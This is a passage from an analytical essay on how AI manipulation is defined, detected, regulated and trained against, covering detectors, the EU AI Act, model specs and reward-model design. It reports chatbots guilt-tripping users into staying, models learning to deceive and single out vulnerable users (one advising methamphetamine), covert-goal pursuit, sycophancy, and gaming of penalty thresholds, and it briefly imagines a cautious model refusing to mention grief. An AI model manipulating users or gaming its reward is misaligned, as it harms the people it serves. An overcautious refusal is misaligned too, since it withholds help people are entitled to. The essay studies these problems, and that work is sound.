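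The taxonomy looks like a cluster theory, because not every feature has to be present. But the study also describes manipulation as "critically" involving an undisclosed objective that the user has not consented to. If that is a necessary condition, a chatbot that nagged openly could never be manipulative, however high it scored on the other two features. The study leaves open whether the condition is necessary.

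It did test whether existing detectors could predict how far people's beliefs moved. Of nine scores based on earlier research, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the shift, at just 0.137. The instructions written for film and courtroom dialogues had almost no predictive value.

Whether this counts against the detectors depends on how manipulation is defined. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, psychological manipulation has to succeed, so a valid measure of it should be related to what people end up believing or doing. If an attempt is enough, as Sunstein and Akbulut et al. think, a detector could classify every conversation correctly without predicting which users changed their minds. The researchers take the second view, describing detectors as classifiers of language rather than predictors of behaviour.

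### Influence without full awareness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) ties manipulation to the target's lack of full awareness. This suits a government report on AI, since people often cannot tell what a chatbot is trying to do. But it covers trickery better than pressure. The sulking husband's wife knows exactly what he is doing, so by this criterion he would not be manipulating her.

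It is also unclear what people have to be aware of. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics as they occur and explains the hidden incentives behind them. One person who tried an early version said they had felt pushed without knowing how, until the labels made it clearer. Before seeing the labels, that person was aware of being influenced but not of the method.

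Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from her. In their main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw labels moved 78% less towards that aim than those who didn't. This is good evidence that awareness weakens the influence, but it doesn't show that awareness stops the influence from being manipulation. Someone who recognizes a guilt trip and resists it may still complain that the chatbot tried to manipulate her.

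### What European law settles by stipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

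The harm condition keeps the ban from reaching harmless cases, so lawmakers don't have to settle the philosophers' disputes over whether Cohen's harmless cases are really manipulation, or whether manipulation is wrong in itself. The distortion condition excludes messages that annoy people without changing their decisions. A distorting effect is enough to meet that condition, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour.

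However, the Act doesn't define "manipulative". The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines explain the term in terms of people's autonomy and free choice, and contrast it with lawful persuasion. The conditions about distortion and harm narrow the ban, but a regulator still has to decide whether a technique is manipulative or merely persuasive.

These conditions also make the legal concept hard to measure in an experiment. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to their participants. They can study only small harms and ask whether these might add up across a society.

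### A chatbot that objects to goodbye

Companion chatbots are designed to act as friends or partners, and some discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when people said goodbye. About four in ten replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, these tactics kept people in the conversation longer, apparently out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

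In a hypothetical case, Sana tells her companion chatbot, Robin, that she is going to bed. Robin replies that it has waited for her all day and will be lonely if she goes. She feels bad, stays for 20 minutes and then goes to sleep. She knows that Robin is a program, but not that the company designed it to keep people talking. The *CogManip* scores in the table are guesses at what its judge would give.

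| Test | Verdict on Robin's reply | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues | Manipulative, because it appeals to guilt | Different wording from Robin |
| *CogManip* | 8 out of 150: 5 for emotional blackmail and 3 for dependency | Private reasoning that shows no plan to keep her there |
| Bengio and colleagues' awareness test | Manipulative if she has to know the company's aim, but perhaps not if noticing the guilt trip is enough | A clear notice that Robin is designed to prolong conversations |
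| Article 5 | Probably not banned, because losing 20 minutes of sleep is not significant harm | Months of such nights that damage her health |

*CogManip*'s score looks low compared with averages above 30 because Robin used only two strategies. A reader who saw just the total might think the reply was almost innocent.

If we judge the first row by Akbulut and colleagues' definition instead of their cues, we have to ask how guilt affected Sana's reasoning. Robin had not been waiting, so Sana felt guilty about something that never happened, and the reply probably counts as manipulation. But suppose Sana had asked a study chatbot to hold her to her promises, and it reminded her that a classmate was relying on her to finish her half of a presentation that night. She might feel just as guilty, and the cue would still be present. Yet the guilt would fit the facts and help her decide well, so this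 reply would not be manipulation under the definition.

PUPPET would separate the two chatbots more clearly, because Robin serves an aim that Sana doesn't know about and plays on her loneliness, whereas the study chatbot openly does what she asked.

### Which scores can be compared

Each of these tests takes a side in the philosophical dispute, though its designers don't always say so.

| Test | Must the influence be hidden? | Must it cause harm beyond the influence itself? | Closest philosophical view |
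|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues' definition | No | No | Manipulation bypasses or undermines reason |
| Akbulut and colleagues' cues | No | No | Disjunctive |
| *CogManip* | Yes by definition, but not for every strategy | No | Scalar, with a disjunctive list of strategies |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Apparently | No, harm is a separate question | Cluster concept, not moralized |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, at least partly | No | Trickery |
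| Article 5 | No | Yes | A stipulated definition for a legal purpose |

Akbulut and colleagues' 8.8% for Gemini is the share of replies with at least one of eight cues, whereas a *CogManip* score adds up how strongly a whole conversation shows 15 strategies. The 8.8% therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a *CogManip* average of 30 out of 150. Converting that average to 20% would not help, because it would be a percentage of the maximum score, not of replies.

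Smith and colleagues' definition and the cue test can classify the same conversations in opposite ways. Gemini pursued a covert goal in every conversation in the DeepMind study, even when it was instructed not to deceive anyone. By Smith and colleagues' definition, it was probably trying to manipulate everyone it talked to, but more than 90% of its replies in the non-explicit condition were free of manipulation by the cue test.

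Scores from simulated users can also differ from scores from real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participants, the rate of cues without explicit steering was 22.3%, compared with 8.8% for real participants. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave, although they could also give Gemini more adversarial instructions when no real person would see the replies. *CogManip*'s totals may be inflated in the same way.

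A developer can't tell from a model's score on one of these tests whether the model complies with Article 5. A model might use none of the eight cues and still distort a vulnerable person's decisions by leaving out facts. Another might often appeal to guilt but never do enough harm to break the law.

Comparisons are most reliable when the definition, the judge and the kind of users stay the same, as they did when Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini's replies about public policy under two sets of instructions. Even then, a lower rate may only mean that the model has switched to tactics that aren't on the list. Akbulut and colleagues favour publishing a profile of a model's behaviour rather than a single score. If a developer reported each cue separately, along with what users noticed and how much they were influenced, readers could apply their own definitions. For example, someone who thinks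 manipulation has to be hidden could exclude guilt trips that users recognised.

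## Training a model to avoid something that has no agreed definition

Readers can apply their own definitions to a profile of a model's behaviour, but a developer training a model not to manipulate people has to decide which replies to discourage. Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, doubt that anyone can specify manipulation without first specifying some of what people value. Their doubt resembles the moralized view.

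### Telling manipulation from explanation

In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong responds to a participant named David, who thought it reasonable to assume that some tolerable specification of manipulation exists in principle. Armstrong imagines himself as a well-meaning person who knows more than you and wants to tell you something important. He will simplify, leave out details, stress what helps you follow and play down what would confuse you, but a clever manipulator does all of this too. Requiring honesty doesn't distinguish the two, because someone can manipulate people just by choosing the order of true facts.

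Armstrong concludes that the only difference seems to be whether you understand the situation better at the end. But Armstrong thinks that rewarding an AI system for improving people's understanding amounts to rewarding it for manipulation, because the system is aiming at particular states of mind. A commenter objects that a teacher would then be manipulating her students, and adds that teachers measure understanding well enough. The objection seems right, since few of philosophers' proposed definitions count every attempt to change someone's mind as manipulation. Armstrong replies that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we have to use some of our values to tell the difference.

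David gives an example in which better understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose you believe that one slot machine pays £1 a go on average and another pays £2. In fact they pay 50p and about 67p, so you play the better one. Someone then shows you many true results from the second machine, until you correctly believe that it pays 67p. You now know more, but you switch to the first machine, which you still think pays £1, and get about 17p less a go. David would call this manipulation if the person did it on purpose.

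We could answer that you need to understand everything that bears on your choice, including the first machine, but what bears on a choice depends on what the chooser wants. If a surgeon doesn't mention that an operation will scar the patient's hand, the omission may hardly matter to one patient but matter a great deal to another who models jewellery. We therefore need to know what a patient cares about to tell whether the surgeon misled her.

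This is probably the best version of Armstrong's argument, but it doesn't support the moralized view. The patient's values are a fact about her, and someone who thought modelling was a waste of a life could still see that the surgeon had withheld something she needed to know. Armstrong claims only that a specification would have to include some human values, not all of them.

David also points out that the failure of naive specifications doesn't show that no specification exists. He is right, for the same reason that failed definitions of manipulation don't prove it can't be defined. But this doesn't help a developer much, because she needs a specification she can use. David allows that the right one might be too complex for anyone to understand, or that "manipulation" might cover several conflicting notions.

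Armstrong thinks developers can ban some extreme practices even though no boundary separates manipulation from explanation. He thinks they can also try to give an AI system values close to ours, so that it has less need to manipulate us. The commenter who raised the case of the teacher suggests defining what counts as explaining something and allowing only that, just as a secure computer system may block everything that isn't on an approved list. Armstrong thinks explanation can be defined, but he is less confident about "explanation with no manipulation". An approved list would also have to include comfort, jokes and encouragement, which are usually harmless but aren't explanations.

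### What developers tell their models

Developers already train models to avoid manipulation without an agreed definition of it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave, and they train their models to follow these documents.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training its model, Claude, on a simple list. Anthropic's new document, *Claude’s Constitution*, defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". The word "illegitimate" leaves much open, but the document also lists some legitimate means: sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and sound arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". Claude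 may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

As a rough test, Anthropic also considers it a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't feel comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. This resembles the hypothetical disclosure test that Dowding and Oprea proposed for politics.

It is hard to tell which philosophical view Anthropic has adopted. One passage describes manipulation as involving an unethical act, which suggests a moralized definition. Another asks Claude not to manipulate people "in ethically and epistemically problematic ways", a qualification that would be unnecessary if all manipulation were wrong. Anthropic's ban on exploiting biases is stricter than Gibert's theory, since the saleswoman in her example, who shows customers the suits before the sweaters, would violate the ban.

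One of Anthropic's examples shows how much the definition leaves to judgement. A pet has died of a preventable illness, and its owner asks whether he could have done something differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done, but Claude could point out that hindsight gives a clarity he didn't have at the time, and that his grief reflects how much he cared. Elsewhere, Anthropic says Claude should not create false impressions through methods such as selective emphasis. The two passages are consistent if the emphasis leaves the owner with a true impression, but Claude has to judge whether it does. Armstrong's difficulty arises here in practice, because a kind reply and a misleading one may use the same method.

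Anthropic usually prefers judgement to rules because rules can't cover every situation, though it concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms, such as helping to build mass-casualty weapons. Manipulating a user isn't on that list. The honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions. If a user wants help manipulating someone else, Claude is supposed to weigh the likely harm.

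OpenAI has relied more on separate rules. The first version of its Model Spec, described in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this forbids honest persuasion as well as manipulation, so the model wouldn't need to tell them apart. Under the February 2025 version, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the model should instead seek the truth together with users and not steer them with an agenda of its own. This rule is much closer to banning concealed purposes than to banning influence.

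The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It doesn't define manipulation there, and the commitment is more about people who misuse a model than about a model that manipulates its own users. A new section in the same version comes closer to addressing manipulation by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, and gives examples about closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. The latest update in the notes, from 18 August 2026, clarifies how models should relate to teenagers, and none of the changes OpenAI lists there mentions manipulation.

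Anthropic gives its model a definition, a list of acceptable means and a test, then asks it to use judgement. OpenAI gives its model narrower rules with examples, and ranks them by authority to settle conflicts. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, partly because it values human autonomy. Neither company's guidance settles every borderline message.

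Researchers have started to test whether models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's own rules, but lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against an earlier constitution. Both models are now old, and in these comparisons the judge came from the same developer as the model. If both applied the same wrong interpretation of "manipulation", the error wouldn't show in the score. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has since built.

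### From labels to training signals

A written rule doesn't change a model's behaviour until the developer turns it into something the training process can use. A common method has four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same request.
2. People, or a language model that has read the developer's principles, label the replies or rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements for replies that nobody has labelled.
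4. The developer adjusts the first model so that replies with high predicted scores become more likely, and then repeats the process.

Suppose the reward model estimates how helpful a reply is, *h*, and the chance that an annotator would call it manipulative, *p*. The developer might then train the first model to maximize

reward = *h* − *kp*,

where *k* is the weight she gives to avoiding manipulation. The training process has no access to the concept of manipulation except through *p*. If annotators count every mention of guilt as manipulative, the model will learn to avoid mentioning guilt.

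Errors in *p* also matter more during training than in a test, because training steers the model toward replies that score well. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible replies to a user, 50 of them manipulative, and a filter catches 90% of the manipulative replies and passes all others. Five of the 955 replies that pass are manipulative, so a chatbot choosing among them at random would send a manipulative one about 0.5% of the time. But if users give manipulative replies the highest ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to send whichever passing reply users will rate highest, it will send one of those five every time.

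Such errors are likely in uncertain cases, because the reward model learned from labels on which people disagreed. A fixed cut-off is also a problem. If the filter blocks replies with a *p* of 0.5 or more, and pressure increases sales, a chatbot rewarded for sales will do best with replies just below 0.5. Some taxpayers similarly keep their income just under the threshold for a higher rate.

In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and trip booking. The models reliably learned to deceive and manipulate. One advised a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

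People who disagree about borderline cases would probably all condemn that advice, so the vagueness of "manipulation" didn't cause the problem, though it may have made it harder to solve. Williams and colleagues tried using a language model as a judge to filter out bad replies during training. This helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, and real ones might have complained more. But in spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

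Users' approval is an especially poor label for manipulation, because people who don't notice that a chatbot has manipulated them may thank it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied a more general form of this problem, in which a system learns its goal while pursuing it and can gain by influencing what it learns. According to *Reward function learning the value function*, this is hard to rule out when a system learns from human feedback on its own actions, and developers may have to accept a small amount of manipulation in exchange for other benefits. Paid annotators who aren't the target of a message are harder to win over than the user, but they know less about the user's life.

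### Three votes out of five

Joel tells a chatbot he is going to skip his father's birthday to finish a report. The chatbot replies, "You told me you still regret missing his last one, and he may not have many more." Both statements are true. Three of five annotators call the reply manipulative because it uses guilt and the thought of his father's death. The other two think it is something a good friend would say.

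The developer could record the majority's answer as 1, meaning "manipulative", or record a soft label of 0.6, the share of annotators who chose that answer. A standard way to train a model on a label *y* is to minimize

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

This is smallest when *p* equals *y*. The majority label therefore trains the reward model to predict with certainty that replies like this one are manipulative, while the soft label trains it to predict a probability that reflects the divided opinion.

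The majority label is also less reliable than it looks. If only 40% of all possible annotators would call the reply manipulative, a majority of a five-person panel would still call it manipulative about 32% of the time. The soft label comes from the same five votes, so it is no better at estimating what people in general would say, but it doesn't record a close vote as a certainty.

With the soft label, whether to flag the reply depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *M* be the cost of missing a manipulative reply and *F* the cost of flagging an innocent one. Passing the reply has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

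*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. The table applies both thresholds to the reply to Joel.

| Policy | Threshold | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of flagging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 4, a false alarm 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Flag |
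| A miss costs 1, a false alarm 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | Pass |

The maker of a companion chatbot for teenagers might reasonably choose the first policy. A service for people putting off difficult family decisions might choose the second, because bland replies would be useless to them. With the majority label, *p* would be close to 1 and both companies would flag the reply, even though they have good reason to choose differently.

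The calculation treats 0.6 as the probability that the reply is manipulative. This makes sense if there is a right answer and the annotators are imperfect judges of it. If they disagree because they have different standards, there may be no such probability. The developer could then read 0.6 as the share of users who would object to the reply by their own standards, and use the same formula to keep the total harm down. She shouldn't read it as a degree of manipulation, since everyone might agree that a reply is manipulative, but only slightly.

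Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error requires a moral judgement, so two developers with identical labels can train their models differently. This doesn't show that "manipulation" is itself a moralized concept. Doctors order a scan on weaker evidence when the suspected tumour would be deadly, but calling something a tumour isn't a moral judgement.

### Ways to train, and how each can fail

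A developer could penalize separate tactics instead of manipulation as a whole, much as we replaced the question of whether the gym's email manipulated Leo with five claims about the email. This works best for tactics that a judge can check against facts, such as inventing a deadline. But the model may switch to tactics that aren't on the list, or succeed without any. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a chatbot with only a hidden aim moved people towards harmful choices nearly as effectively as one that also used explicit psychological strategies. Penalizing those strategies might therefore have made little difference.

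Penalizing "appeals to guilt" would also suppress the reply to Joel. The developer could penalize only guilt that doesn't fit the facts, but the judge would have to determine whether Joel really regrets missing the last birthday. Anthropic also worries about narrow rules because, it says, training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model that has to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings might learn that it is the sort of assistant that cares more about covering itself than about the person. A model that learns never to mention regret might go wrong in a similar way.

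One alternative is to penalize influence itself, by having a model predict how much each reply will change the user's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, leading language models' predictions correlated at about 0.3 to 0.5 with the measured changes, which is better than the tactic detectors did. But the penalty would also discourage good explanations, because they change beliefs too. Taken to the extreme, a chatbot trained this way would be following OpenAI's old default of not trying to change anyone's mind.

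Graded penalties, as in the formula with *kp*, avoid the incentive to stay just below a cut-off. But the model will still manipulate whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. If *k* is 5, a reply with a *p* of 0.6 loses 3 points, so a flattering reply that gains 4 points from the user's approval still nets 1 point. The honest reminder to Joel also loses 3 points, while a bland answer such as "It's your decision" might have a *p* of 0.04 and lose only 0.2. The reminder will then win only if the reward model rates it at least 2.8 points more helpful, which is unlikely if that model was trained on ratings from users who prefer not to hear such reminders. Raising *k* would discourage the flattery, but it would make the honest reminder even less likely.

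A developer could also preserve annotators' disagreement by training the reward model to predict how each annotator, or each group of annotators, would answer. Suppose one annotator in five recognizes a tactic because a former partner used it on her. This method keeps her answer, which a majority vote would discard, but it also keeps the answers of annotators who were careless or who objected to a message because they disliked its politics. The developer still has to decide whose answer the model should follow. If the model follows the standard of whichever annotators most resemble the user, it may learn which users put up with pressure. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to identify the vulnerable 2% of users even without this method.

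A developer could also refer uncertain cases to people, for example by flagging replies that score above 0.8, passing those below 0.2 and having human reviewers decide the rest. This suits the preparation of training data, where reviewers can take their time and ask for more context, but it is hard to do in a live conversation. A service that sends a million replies a day and refers 3% of them would need 250 hours of reviewing a day at 30 seconds per reply. Tired reviewers might flag anything emotional, and a model that loses reward whenever it causes a referral would learn to avoid emotional subjects. The reviewers may also be as divided as the annotators were. More time will help if they lack information about Joel, but not if they disagree about whether it is fair to mention his father's age.

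A model given written principles can consider features of a case that no label records. Joel's chatbot could apply Anthropic's test by asking whether he would be upset to learn why it mentioned the last birthday. He probably wouldn't be, since the reason is obvious from the reply. Robin, the companion chatbot that pretended to have waited all day for Sana, would fail the test if Sana would be upset to learn that the company had designed it to keep her talking. But the test may not work for the people who most need protection, because someone who has become dependent on a companion chatbot might forgive it for anything.

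Principles can fail in ways that are difficult to see from outside. The model applies its own understanding of words like "illegitimate" and "weakness", and that understanding may differ between subjects, as GPT-5 Chat's threshold did between film scripts and courtrooms. A cautious model might decide that grief is a weakness and refuse to mention it. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic base its definitions of ethical terms on human rights law. This would give outsiders a shared text to argue from, but nobody could use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to decide whether to remind Joel of his father's age. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object in *The Code Is Not the Law* that the language of constitutions and virtues risks obscuring who holds the power to shape a model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. The objection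 has some force here. A model's judgement may be why it wrongly treats a message as manipulative, but the developer chose to rely on that judgement and decided how to train it.

A developer can check whether any training method suppresses honest emotional appeals by adapting the test for detectors that pairs a true account with an invented one. In one conversation, Joel has said that he regrets missing the last birthday, and in the other he hasn't. Good training should stop the model from mentioning his regret in the second conversation but not in the first. If the model stops mentioning it in both, a developer who measured only how often the model manipulated people would count this as an improvement.
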